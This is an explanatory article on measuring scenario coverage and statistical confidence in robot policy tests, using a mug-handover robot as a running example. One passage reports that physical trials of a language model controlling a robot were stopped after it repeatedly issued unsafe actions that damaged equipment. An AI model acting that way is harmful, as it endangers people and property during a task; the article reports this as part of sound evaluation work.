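# Measuring Scenario Coverage in Robot Testing

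## Why the number of episodes does not describe a test

Scenario coverage is the share of a stated set of conditions, such as surfaces, light levels and human movements, that a robot met during a test. The idea comes from software engineering, where testers have long counted the lines or branches of a program that their tests execute. Papers on robot learning more often report the percentage of runs that succeeded. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, complained that many authors report this percentage with little or no information about the test conditions.

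### Episodes and success rates

A robot's *policy* is the program, today usually a trained neural network, that turns camera images, other sensor readings and instructions into movements. To test it, an experimenter sets up a task and lets the robot run until it succeeds, fails or runs out of time. One such run is an *episode* (papers also say trial or rollout), and the *success rate* is the fraction of episodes that succeed. Tests often use few episodes. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for robots, typically used 20 per task in simulation and 10 on a real robot. It scored an episode 1 if the robot met the success condition at any moment and 0 otherwise, so a handover would count as a success even if the mug slipped a second later.

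More episodes make the success rate more precise. If a policy succeeds with a fixed probability p under given conditions, and no episode influences another, the success rate over n episodes has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Four times as many episodes therefore halve the error and tighten any confidence bound on the success rate. Pasch, Wiest and colleagues (2026) used 20 runs per configuration in *RoboVAST*, a framework for testing robots in simulation. With 20 runs, the standard error is at most about 0.11, and with 1,000 it would be under 0.016. But episodes are not always independent. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated factory tasks, each job depends on the state that earlier jobs left behind, so counting the jobs as separate observations would make the result seem more precise than it is.

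The p in this formula is specific to the test conditions. A thousand episodes at one table under one lamp give a precise value of p for that table and lamp. That value applies to a wet mug in low sun only to the extent that there is reason to think the robot behaves similarly in both settings.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two policies for a shirt-folding robot, running each five times from each of five starting conditions, and the policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of episodes. Both succeeded every time from three of the starts and mostly failed from a fourth, so an experimenter who happened to give one policy the easy starts would have found a large difference between them. After the laboratory was reorganised, the team ran one policy again from four of the same starts. It had previously succeeded in 13 of 20 episodes from those starts, but now it failed in all 8, including 4 from starts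 where it had never failed before. A policy with an unchanged 65% success rate would fail eight times in a row less than once in 4,000 attempts. No number of extra episodes before the reorganisation would have revealed the problem. *Mulligan* (2026), a paper on data collection for robot learning, cites this drop in performance as the reason for alternating between the policies it compares within a single session. Alternating keeps the comparison fair, but it does not show how the policies would perform in another room.

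*RoboRecover* (2026) compared six policies on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. Every policy succeeded in at least 85.17% of episodes that began from the predefined starting states. When episodes began from states that the robot's earlier movements had disturbed, with the same tasks and success criterion, the best policy succeeded in 64.40%.

Repeated runs are still useful for separating failures caused by the test conditions from failures caused by chance. Pasch and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot navigating indoors in 5,480 configurations, with 20 runs of each. In the safety tests, 10,065 runs failed, and 94% of these failures came from configurations where all 20 runs failed. For those configurations, the last 15 runs added little to the first five. In the robustness tests, which used long tasks and degraded sensors, only 33% of the failures came from configurations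 that failed every time, so a single run would often have been misleading.

### A robot hands a mug to a person

A *scenario* describes the conditions of an episode and how they unfold. In one scenario for a robot that hands a mug to a person, the mug is heavy and oily, low sun shines into the camera, and the person reaches out, then pulls their hand back while someone else walks past. A *dimension* is one property of the conditions that the tester varies on purpose. A *level* is one value, or range of values, of a dimension. The mug test has five dimensions.

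| Dimension | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Friction of the mug's surface | dry, damp, oily | 3 |
| Mass of the mug | low, medium, high | 3 |
| The person's timing | early, on cue, late, withdraws | 4 |
| Light | bright, dim, glare | 3 |
| Bystander | absent, crossing | 2 |

A *cell* is a combination of one level from each dimension. The mug test has 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 216 cells, such as "dry, medium mass, on cue, bright, no bystander". *Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) describes a similar grid for a self-driving car, where 15 road junction shapes and 4 kinds of road user make 60 cells.

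The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a system's makers intend it to work. The term comes from automated driving, where the conditions include weather, geography, time of day and type of road. For the mug robot, the domain might be an indoor kitchen, an adult receiver and no boiling liquid, but a child may still reach for the mug. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) point out that a vehicle has to deal safely with every condition it meets on the road, some of which may fall outside the domain its engineers designed it for.

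The *operational profile* is how often each condition occurs in real use. A change in this mix can change a score even when the robot stays the same. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and a tester with the opposite mix measures 86%. With Germany's ratio of about three dogs to every four cats, the accuracy would be 90.7%. Similarly, suppose the mug robot succeeds with 99% of dry mugs, 95% of damp ones and 70% of oily ones. It would score 88% on a test with equal numbers of each, but 97% in a home where 80% of the mugs are dry, 15% damp and 5% oily.

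### Two suites of 1,000 episodes

*Coverage* is the share of a stated set of conditions that a test suite has reached. De Gelder and colleagues, following Alexander and colleagues, reject kilometres driven and scenarios simulated as coverage measures because both can grow without limit and so yield no percentage. A count of episodes can also grow without limit, so it does not show what share of the conditions has been tested.

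Let suite A consist of 1,000 episodes in the single cell "dry, medium mass, on cue, bright, no bystander", and let suite B consist of 5 episodes in each of 200 cells. A paper could describe either one as "1,000 episodes". Suite A covers 1 cell of 216, or 0.5%, and suite B covers 93%. (Testers can also count pairs or larger combinations of levels in place of whole cells, which gives t-way coverage.)

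Suppose the policy drops the mug whenever the mug is oily and the person withdraws. Those two levels occur together in 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 cells, one for each combination of mass, light and bystander. Suite A tests none of these cells, so its success rate may well be 100%. Suite B leaves out only 16 cells, so it must test at least 2 of the 18 and produce at least 10 dropped mugs.

Suite B covers more cells than suite A but measures each one less precisely. If the policy fails one time in ten in some cell, suite B's five episodes there will all succeed with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Suite A would measure the same failure rate in its own cell to within about 2 percentage points. Suite B also cannot detect a fault that occurs only in one of the 16 cells it misses. Its 93% coverage is the share of cells that the robot entered, and the robot may have failed in many of them.

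The count can also be too high if the tester takes it from the plan. An episode's script may call for the person to withdraw, but that won't happen if the robot drops the mug before the person reaches for it. *Realised coverage* counts only the conditions that occurred during the episode. Alexander and colleagues prefer this kind of count for their junctions, where the tester ticks a box only once the car has met a lorry at a junction of that shape, not when the map merely contains both.

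### The assumption behind a cell

Five episodes can stand for a whole cell only if the robot behaves the same way throughout the cell. This assumption, called the *uniformity hypothesis*, is older than robot learning. Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991) argued in *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications* that anyone who accepts a program after a finite set of tests assumes something about the untested inputs, usually without stating it. Stronger assumptions allow smaller test sets. Practical testing lies between assuming as little as possible, which requires trying every input, and assuming that the program is correct, which requires no tests. *Testing data types implementations from algebraic specifications* (2008) connects the uniformity hypothesis to the common practice of dividing the possible inputs into subsets and testing one member of each. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline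 of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, give the example of a car's brakes. If the tester treats speeds from 0 to 5 km/h as one range, a test at 3.1 km/h has to stand for 4.9 km/h as well.

A learned policy may succeed in one episode and fail in the next within the same cell, so the hypothesis needs a weaker form. Wiesbrock asks the tester to keep dividing cells until the failure rate is likely to be equal across samples from the same cell. He concedes that hardly anyone could do this systematically with realistic means, and recommends dividing as finely as the tester can.

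For the mug robot, "glare" may come from a window on the left or a lamp overhead. If the policy loses sight of the person's hand only when the light comes from the left, five successes under the lamp are no evidence that it can handle light from the window, although both conditions count as the same cell. The tester can split glare into two levels, but this raises the number of cells from 216 to 288, so each cell gets fewer of the 1,000 episodes on average. The hypothesis failed for the shirt-folding robot. The experimenters matched the starting conditions they controlled, but something else in the room changed the result.

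Alexander and colleagues therefore hold that a coverage criterion is of little use unless there is reason to believe it separates situations by the differences that matter. That reason might come from past trouble with similar systems, an abstract model of the robot, or a systematic analysis of its surroundings. They admit that a tester could cover all sixty of their categories without running the cases that expose a fault.

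### What the grid leaves out

Suppose the tester extends suite B to all 216 cells. Coverage is now 100%, but the grid still has no dimension for the direction of the handle, for a mug made of clear glass or for hot tea. *Completeness* describes whether the stated set of conditions includes everything that matters. De Gelder and colleagues show that driving data can have full coverage even when the description is incomplete. If an analyst sorts all driving into "on a motorway" and "not on a motorway", every moment of a recorded journey fits a category, so coverage over time is complete. The description may still omit the path of the car in the next lane. Their paper contains four formulas for coverage but understandably leaves the measurement of completeness to future research, since a tester can count the empty cells in a grid but has no way to count the dimensions that nobody thought of.

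Testers cannot vary everything, so they choose dimensions that are relevant to risk. A dimension is risk-relevant if changing its level changes the chance of a failure or the severity of the resulting harm. Friction changes the chance of a drop. A crossing bystander may not change that chance but can make a drop more harmful, because the mug can hit a second person. Mass may affect both the chance and the severity. The colour of the kitchen wall probably affects neither, but this needs checking if the policy works from camera images. Test results can help testers choose dimensions. The wheeled robot of Pasch and colleagues failed mostly at corners, in doorways and near walls, and rarely in open areas or straight corridors, even those where it often drove, so the building's layout is a risk-relevant dimension for that robot. Rare cases can also be relevant to risk. People may seldom pull back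 from an oily mug, and the operational profile would give that case little weight, but it may be the one that injures somebody.

### Four answers to what makes a suite adequate

Some testers sample episodes in the proportions of the robot's real use and calculate how low a failure rate the results support. Others name the dimensions along which episodes vary beforehand and require the test suite to cover their levels and combinations. Safety engineers tend to start with the hazardous situations and interactions a robot can get into and check whether the suite has reached them, drawing on situation coverage. A fourth approach is to search for failures directly, using the outcome of each episode to choose the conditions of the next.

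## Counting trials sampled from the robot's expected use

Suppose a tester could list every handover that mug robots will make in real kitchens next year and pick 1,000 of them at random as test episodes. Some would involve a wet mug or low sun, and a few a child or a clear glass mug. The sample would also include hot tea, which the grid of 216 cells leaves out. The tester would not have to name any of these conditions, because each would turn up in the sample about as often as it does in use. The share of failures in the sample would then estimate the share of failures in use, and the tester could calculate the margin of error with elementary statistics.

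The margin of error also does not depend on how many conditions can vary. Adding a sixth dimension with three levels would raise the number of cells from 216 to 648, but a random sample of 1,000 episodes would estimate the overall failure rate just as precisely.

### A run without failures

Let p be the probability that the robot fails in a randomly drawn episode. If the episodes are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can rule out every p that would give such a run less than a 5% chance. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so the upper bound on the failure rate is

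p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The bound has 95% confidence, so testers who use this method will set it below the true failure rate at most 5% of the time. For large n it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder written for surgeons, takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns against assuming that a technique is safe because no patient has yet been harmed.

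| Episodes, all successful | Upper bound on failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 25% |
| 216 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

A robot that drops more than one mug in five could therefore still complete a dozen handovers without a drop. One success in each of the 216 cells gives the 1.4% bound only if all the cells are equally common in the kitchen.

The policy that drops the mug whenever the mug is oily and the person withdraws would fail this way in 0.2% of handovers if 5% of mugs were oily and people withdrew in 4% of handovers, independently of the mug. A random sample of 1,000 handovers would contain two such failures on average, but there is about a 14% chance that it would contain none. In that case, the tester would correctly report a failure rate below 0.3%. Suite B, with five episodes in each of 200 cells, would have produced at least ten dropped mugs, but the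 tester could not have learned from it how often this happens in a home.

### When some episodes fail

*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) calculates bounds for tests that include failures. Its method requires independent episodes drawn from the same conditions, but no model of the robot or its surroundings. For tasks that either succeed or fail, the standard bound (Clopper–Pearson) is the success rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur 5% of the time. With no failures, this gives the formula above. The paper uses a slightly tighter version that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, so two testers with identical results can get slightly different bounds.

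They applied it to a robot that had learned from human demonstrations to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. With new objects on the table, none of them red, the robot succeeded in 38 of 50 episodes. With a second red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50. The lower bounds on the success rate were 64.1% and 3.5%, respectively. A user who needs a success rate of 60% could accept the robot when there is no second red object, although the lower bound exceeds 60% by only 4.1 percentage points, compared with 16 for the observed rate of 76%.

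Some tasks have a graded score, such as how far the mug tilts during the handover. An average can hide a few very bad episodes, so Vincent and colleagues bound the whole distribution of scores. Let F(x) be the true fraction of episodes that score x or worse, and let Fₙ(x) be the fraction in a sample of n. With 95% confidence, F(x) ≤ Fₙ(x) + ε for all x at once. A simple formula for the margin is ε = √(ln 20/(2n)), which is about 0.17 for 50 episodes and 0.04 for 1,000. Their own calculation gives a slightly smaller margin. If one mug in 50 tilted past 30 degrees, the true share could still be 19%. The margin is this wide because the bound covers every threshold, including any the tester chooses after seeing the scores. A tester who fixes a single threshold beforehand gets a tighter upper bound, which is 5.8% after 50 episodes without a failure.

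The team tested the method on five simulated tasks by building 100 bounds, each from 40 episodes, and comparing them with estimates from 1,000 episodes. The target was for 95% of the bounds to hold, and 90% to 97% did, depending on the task and type of score.

### Comparing two policies and stopping early

These guarantees fail if the tester keeps running episodes until the result looks good, because each extra check is another chance to stop on a lucky result. But robot time is expensive, and a clear difference between two policies may show after a few episodes. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, Robotics: Science and Systems, 2026) gives a test that allows early stopping.

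The tester runs the old and new policies in pairs and keeps a running total of the evidence, starting at 1. After each pair, the tester multiplies the total by 1 + ξ(r_new − r_old). The scores r and the number ξ all lie between 0 and 1, and the tester must choose ξ before seeing the pair's result. If the total reaches 20, the tester stops and declares the new policy better. With ξ fixed at 0.5, a pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the total by 1.5, and a pair in which only the old one succeeds halves it, so the tester could stop after eight wins without a loss.

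If the new policy is no better than the old one, the multiplier averages at most 1, so the total does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the tester checks it. The method's efficiency depends on the choice of ξ, which Snyder and colleagues adjust using the results of earlier pairs.

They replayed data from an earlier study that compared two policies on five physical tasks, with 50 episodes per policy and task. With partial credit for completed steps, their test needed 286 of the 500 physical episodes and 598 of 2,000 simulated ones. When they counted only full successes, the best sequential method needed 376 physical and 1,280 simulated episodes. Part of this reduction comes from measuring something different, because a policy can make more progress on average without finishing the task more often.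 In an apple-cutting task, the test distinguished the policies after 29 episodes each with partial credit, but not after 50 when only full successes counted. The test also only ranks policies, so the better of two mug robots may still drop too many mugs.

### What to record besides success

A bound on the failure rate is only as clear as the definition of failure. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe watching a robot that poured ice into a sink, hesitated, then put the cup down and tipped it over. Two of them judged the trial a failure and the third judged it a success. They recommend that someone other than the evaluator write detailed success criteria in advance, and that the evaluator not know which policy is running.

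They also recommend a list of yes-or-no questions about each stage of the task and about collisions. One of their pancake-flipping policies completed the task in only 4 of 23 episodes, but it flipped the pancake in all 23 and mostly failed when it tried to pick the pancake up afterwards. They suggest assessing the quality of movement with measures of smoothness and with formulas that use sensor readings to calculate by how much a robot met or broke a rule such as "do not close the gripper high above the table". Reports should give the number of episodes as well as the percentage, the starting conditions and how they relate to the training data, the dates of the tests, a statistical analysis, and a description of common and surprising failures.

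In their model report, policy A placed an energy bar on a tray in 13 of 20 episodes and policy B in 14, a difference too small for any statistical test to detect. Six of policy A's seven failures were failed grasps or dropped bars. In all six of its failures, policy B picked up the bar but then put it in the wrong place or moved away from the tray. If the object were a mug of hot tea, the two policies' failures would have very different consequences despite the similar success rates.

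### Eight successes out of eight

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, could control a simulated two-armed robot without being trained to do so. In one task, the robot has to find a named object among several and lift it at least 10 cm. Astra succeeded in 42 of the 50 episodes in the benchmark's official protocol, or 84%. In a later experiment on the same task, it succeeded in 8 of 8.

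The two results are consistent. A policy with a true success rate of 84% would succeed in all eight episodes with probability 0.84⁸, or about 25%. Even if the eight episodes had been a random sample, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 31%. If the official episodes count as independent draws from the benchmark's scenes, the 42 successes in 50 give a lower bound of about 73% on the success rate.

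Both results come from the same simulated task and control interface, with up to 100 calls to the model per episode. But for the later experiment, Zhang and colleagues chose eight arrangements of objects that Astra already solved, rather than a random sample. They wanted a baseline for measuring the effect of disturbances such as mirrored camera images, and they state that the perfect baseline score results from this choice. Neither the 25% nor the 31% describes how that score came about, and it would be a mistake to repeat the score as a success rate.

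The selection also affects how to interpret the disturbance results. Astra succeeded in 6 of 8 episodes with mirrored images and in 3 of 8 with only the right wrist camera. It may not always solve an arrangement that it solved once, so the fall from 8 to 6 could be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the fall to 3.

All of these episodes ran in simulation. The team stopped its tests on physical robots after Astra repeatedly issued unsafe actions, some of which damaged equipment, so the 84% is not evidence of how often the same model would succeed on hardware.

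### Adding simulated episodes

A tester can simulate thousands of handovers overnight, but if the simulator has the wrong friction, running more handovers only makes a wrong estimate more precise. *Prediction-powered inference* is a statistical method for combining many easily obtained predictions with a few real measurements. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues applied it to robots in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025).

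The tester draws many environments at random, simulates the policy in all of them, and runs the physical robot in a random few. Each physical trial is paired with a simulated one that has the same object and starting position. The estimate of the physical robot's average score is the average simulated score plus the average difference, physical minus simulated, over the pairs. Suppose the mug robot averages 0.90 in 760 simulated handovers, and the tester repeats 60 of them physically. If the physical scores average 0.07 lower than the simulated scores for the same 60 handovers, the estimate is 0.90 − 0.07 = 0.83.

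The correction removes the simulator's bias on average, so the confidence interval remains valid for the physical robot even if the simulator is poor. A poor simulator widens the interval, because the differences between paired physical and simulated scores vary more. The simulations help only if these differences vary less than the physical scores. When physical and simulated scores have the same variance, this requires their correlation to be above 0.5.

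Badithela and colleagues tested a policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate, using about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They scored each object by averaging five physical runs, so 60 paired trials took 300 runs. At 90% confidence, the physical trials alone gave an interval 0.187 wide. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed it to 0.16, which would have taken over a quarter more physical trials without the simulator. The correlation between physical and simulated scores was 0.72. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, simulation reduced the number of physical trials needed by a little over 20%. When the team left out a difficult starting position, that policy's correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations gave no benefit.

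These savings are modest for a well-matched simulator, and more computing power would not increase them much. The scatter of the differences in the 60 pairs sets a minimum width, which the team's main method reached within 5,000 simulations. Better agreement in individual episodes would help more, but developers often don't measure it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the correlations reported for the simulator WorldEval are across the average results of four policies. A simulator can rank four policies correctly but still predict poorly which handovers will fail.

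The guarantee also requires physical and simulated environments to come from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues used their 120 objects to represent real-world objects, and drew the extra simulated objects from a separate catalogue after removing those with no counterpart in the physical set. The interval is therefore valid for kitchens only to the extent that toy food and catalogue models resemble what people keep in them.

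### The cost of showing that a failure is rare

Testing self-driving cars this way takes a great deal of driving. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that demonstrating reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would have taken the test fleets of the time tens and sometimes hundreds of years. They concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

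By the same arithmetic, a tester would need about 300,000 handovers without a scald to show that the mug robot scalds someone in fewer than one handover in 100,000. At one handover a minute, including the time to refill and reset, that would take 5,000 hours. The result also applies only to the version of the policy that was tested. Retraining may change the failure rate, and the earlier handovers support the new version only to the extent that the tester can argue it behaves like the old one. The method is practical for ordinary drops, since 300 handovers without a drop are enough to claim a rate below 1%.

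Frequent events are easier to bound on the road as well. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Bishop read from the RAND report's graph that a million miles, which 100 cars could drive in a year, would be enough to compare crash rates. Thomas (2016) replied in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that the miles would have to be driven "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as those of the human drivers.

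### Whether the episodes come from real use

Thomas's condition is difficult to meet in a laboratory. No one can draw a random sample of next year's handovers, and before the robot is on sale there may be no record of handovers to sample. In laboratory trials, the person who reaches for the mug is often a colleague who knows how the robot moves and waits for it. Vincent and colleagues state that their bounds are valid only for the environment the episodes came from, and that even sunset during a test session can break the assumption of unchanged conditions. Snyder and colleagues' test also depends on independent, identically distributed episodes, which they list as a limitation.

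Testers cannot reliably guess which differences from real use are harmless. In simulation, Vincent and colleagues changed the colours of objects and backgrounds after training. A green can on a beige floor badly reduced one policy's performance, and a tan block did the same to another, but a blue cube made little difference to a third. They could not explain the pattern. If the laboratory has grey mugs and the customer has white ones, a tester cannot tell by looking whether the measured failure rate still applies.

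Testing in real kitchens helps, but episodes from the same kitchen are not independent. Suppose the robot completes 50 handovers in each of 20 randomly chosen kitchens without a failure. If failures depend mostly on the kitchen, for example on a window behind the counter, repeating the handover there adds little, and the tester has closer to 20 observations than 1,000. The tester can then conclude only that the robot fails in at most 14% of kitchens, which is a much weaker bound than the 0.3% failure rate that 1,000 independent handovers would support.

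The robot's use can also change after the test. A family buys glass mugs, a grandparent with a slow grip moves in, or people grow used to the robot and stop watching it. If no condition becomes more than ten times as common as before, the failure rate can rise at most tenfold, so a bound of 0.3% becomes 3%. A tester who knows the new mix of conditions can get a tighter bound by applying importance weights to the old results. For a condition that never occurred in the old mix, the old episodes provide no bound.

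These are arguably faults of the sample rather than of counting itself. If the sample is representative, the bound applies to how often the robot will fail in use, including failures that no one thought to look for. A percentage of covered cells does not measure that rate. But to judge whether the sample is representative, the tester has to compare the test episodes with real handovers in how wet the mugs were, where the light came from and when people let go, so the tester still has to name the dimensions.

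## Varying named dimensions and covering their combinations

A tester who has named the dimensions can also set them on purpose. A random sample of 1,000 handovers may never combine an oily mug with a person who pulls back, but a tester can produce that combination in the first episode by oiling the mug and asking the person to pull back.

Researchers who prefer this approach list the dimensions, vary them in a controlled way and report a success rate for each. These rates show a developer which conditions the policy cannot handle, but they do not estimate how often the robot will fail in use. Other laboratories can repeat the test because the report lists the conditions.

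### Deriving dimensions from what a change affects

Laboratories cannot compare results if each draws up its own list of dimensions. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) derive their list from a policy's inputs (camera images and a written instruction) and its output (movements). They start from a base task, such as "put carrot on plate", and make a single change. The change is visual if it alters the images at the start of the episode, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if an expert would have to move differently. A change can be one, two or all three of these, which gives 2³ − 1 = 7 categories. Their taxonomy, STAR-Gen, divides the categories into 22 axes, each a group of similar changes.

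| What the change affects | Axes | Example for the mug robot |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 4 | The light is dimmer |
| Instruction | 5 | "Pass me the mug" becomes "give me the mug" |
| Action | 2 | The mug is heavier but looks the same |
| Images and action | 5 | The mug is wider |
| Instruction and action | 4 | The instruction adds "slowly" |
| Images and instruction | 1 | A blue mug replaces the red one, and the instruction names the new colour |
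| All three | 1 | The robot has to hand over a jug |

The person's timing is harder to classify. Whether the person withdraws affects neither the first image nor the instruction, so by these definitions the change is purely behavioural. But the two axes in that category cover hidden properties of objects, such as mass, and of the surroundings, such as surface friction. Gao and colleagues intend the seven categories to be complete, but they chose the 22 axes to include the main challenges in the existing literature, so an axis can be missing because nobody has studied it. A policy with touch sensors would add a fourth kind of change and raise the number of categories to 15.

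Gao and colleagues applied the taxonomy in two case studies on physical robots, running more than 1,600 trials across 14 axes. One study tested open-source policies on tasks based on Bridge V2, a public dataset of robot demonstrations. It covered 13 axes and left out hidden object properties such as mass and friction. The other study used ALOHA 2, a two-armed robot, for longer and more dexterous tasks. Its training dataset contained thousands of hours of demonstrations.

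The studies' main finding is that open-source *vision-language-action models* (policies built on models pretrained on images and text) often struggled with changes to the instruction, despite having learned from internet-scale language data. There were about 115 trials per axis on average, split among several policies, so the studies are better suited to finding large weaknesses than to ranking similar policies.

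### Changing one dimension at a time

Simulation allows many more variants. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the LIBERO tasks along seven dimensions with 21 components. Light, for example, has four components: colour, direction, highlights and shadows. The resulting benchmark has 10,030 task variants. They measured the success of ten policies, changing one dimension at a time. The table shows the results for two of them, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.

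| Dimension changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Background textures | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| Light | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Layout of objects | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% |

The two policies look almost equally good on the original tasks, but π0 nearly always fails when the arm starts in a different pose. Separate scores also show how much extra training helps with each kind of change. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 demonstrations with varied conditions. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a changed starting pose.

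A policy can score well on a dimension because it ignores the input being varied. Rewording the instruction did comparatively little damage, so the team checked whether the policies understood language by giving OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction. On one group of LIBERO tasks, its success rate hardly changed. When they replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce" in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. STAR-Gen puts rewording and changing the target on different axes, because only a new target changes the correct movement. A policy that ignores the instruction can therefore pass a test of rewording but will fail a test with a new target.

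The timing of a change can also matter. LIBERO-Plus makes its changes before the episode starts, while *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) includes 22 such changes and 20 that occur during the episode, such as a target that moves as the robot approaches it. Across 17 policies, the changes made during the episode reduced success by 26.5 percentage points on average. One policy, LingBot-VA, succeeded in 56.7% of episodes when the place to put the object had moved beforehand, but in 29.2% when it moved during the episode. With camera changes, it succeeded in only 6.3% of episodes when the change came beforehand and 60.8% when it came during the episode. A report that lists only "camera position" as a tested dimension could describe either of two very different tests.

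### One episode per variant

Other teams also use LIBERO-Plus. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a policy called ABot-M0 on LIBERO and tested it on LIBERO-Plus without further training. They ran each variant once and averaged the results over all variants.

With 10,030 independent runs, the standard error of such an average is at most about 0.5 percentage points. The average for a dimension with hundreds of variants is also fairly precise. But the overall score gives more weight to dimensions with more variants, and these weights aren't based on how often the conditions occur in a home.

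One episode provides almost no information about how often a policy fails on that variant. By the formula for a run without failures, a single success is compatible at 95% confidence with any failure rate up to 95%. An average success rate of 80% could come from a policy that succeeds four times in five on every variant, or from one that always succeeds on 80% of the variants and always fails on the rest. The difference matters to a developer because a failure that always recurs is much easier to reproduce and study. Running every variant twice would distinguish the two policies, since the first would give two different results on about 32% of variants (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) and the second on none. Pasch and colleagues' wheeled robot showed both patterns, depending on the type of test.

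### Covering every pair of levels in 12 tests

Changing one dimension at a time takes few tests. Suppose the mug robot's baseline is "dry, medium mass, on cue, bright, no bystander". The five dimensions have 2 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 other levels, so the baseline and all single changes take 11 tests. None of them combines an oily mug with a person who withdraws, so a policy that fails only in that case would pass all 11. Testing all 216 cells would reveal the fault but would take about 20 times as many tests.

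Software testers have an intermediate option called *t-way coverage*, the share of all combinations of levels from any t dimensions that appear in at least one test in a suite. A *covering array* is a set of tests with 100% t-way coverage for a chosen t. For t = 2, it contains every pair of levels from different dimensions.

The mug test has 89 such pairs. Friction and mass contribute 3 × 3 = 9, friction and timing 3 × 4 = 12, and the other eight pairs of dimensions 68 in total. Each test sets all five dimensions, so it contains 10 pairs. The 11 single-change tests cover only 50 of the 89 pairs (56%) because they never combine two non-baseline levels. The following 12 tests cover all 89.

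| Test | Timing | Friction | Mass | Light | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | early | dry | low | bright | absent |
| 2 | early | damp | medium | dim | crossing |
| 3 | early | oily | high | glare | absent |
| 4 | on cue | dry | medium | glare | crossing |
| 5 | on cue | damp | high | bright | absent |
| 6 | on cue | oily | low | dim | crossing |
| 7 | late | dry | high | dim | absent |
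| 8 | late | damp | low | glare | crossing |
| 9 | late | oily | medium | bright | absent |
| 10 | withdraws | dry | low | bright | crossing |
| 11 | withdraws | damp | medium | dim | absent |
| 12 | withdraws | oily | high | glare | crossing |

To build the table, the tester writes a block of three rows for each timing level and lists the friction levels in the same order in every block. In the first block, mass and light also follow their usual order. In the second, the tester shifts mass forward from that order by one level and light by two, returning to the start of the list after the last level. In the third, the tester shifts mass from the usual order by two levels and light by one. The fourth block repeats the first.

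Each block contains every level of friction, mass and light once, so each level is paired with every timing. The different shifts in the first three blocks produce all nine combinations of levels for any two of these three dimensions. The tester then alternates "absent" and "crossing" down the last column. Every block has both, so each timing occurs with and without a bystander. Tests 10 to 12 repeat the mug and light settings of tests 1 to 3 with the bystander reversed, so every level of friction, mass and light also occurs both ways.

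A suite of fewer than 12 tests cannot cover all the pairs, because timing and friction alone have 12 pairs and each test contains only one of them. By the same reasoning, full three-way coverage needs at least 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 tests. The 12 tests contain 117 of the 261 three-way combinations and cover 12 of the 216 cells. A report could therefore truthfully give their coverage as 100%, 45% or 6%, depending on whether it counts pairs, three-way combinations or cells.

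Test 12 is the only one in which the mug is oily and the person withdraws. If this combination always makes the policy drop the mug, one episode of test 12 is enough to see it. If it does so half the time, one episode has a 50% chance of missing the fault. With a budget of 1,000 episodes, the tester could run each test 83 times. Repeating test 12 would not help if the fault also required a mug of low mass, because test 12 uses a heavy one.

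Suite B's 200 cells also cover every pair of levels, but a combination of three levels may occupy as few as six cells, so the suite could miss that combination completely.

### How many conditions a failure needs

Pairwise testing became popular for software because of evidence about past faults. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined fault reports for medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. One or two conditions were enough to trigger nearly all the medical-device faults and about three quarters of the browser faults. No fault in these systems needed more than six conditions.

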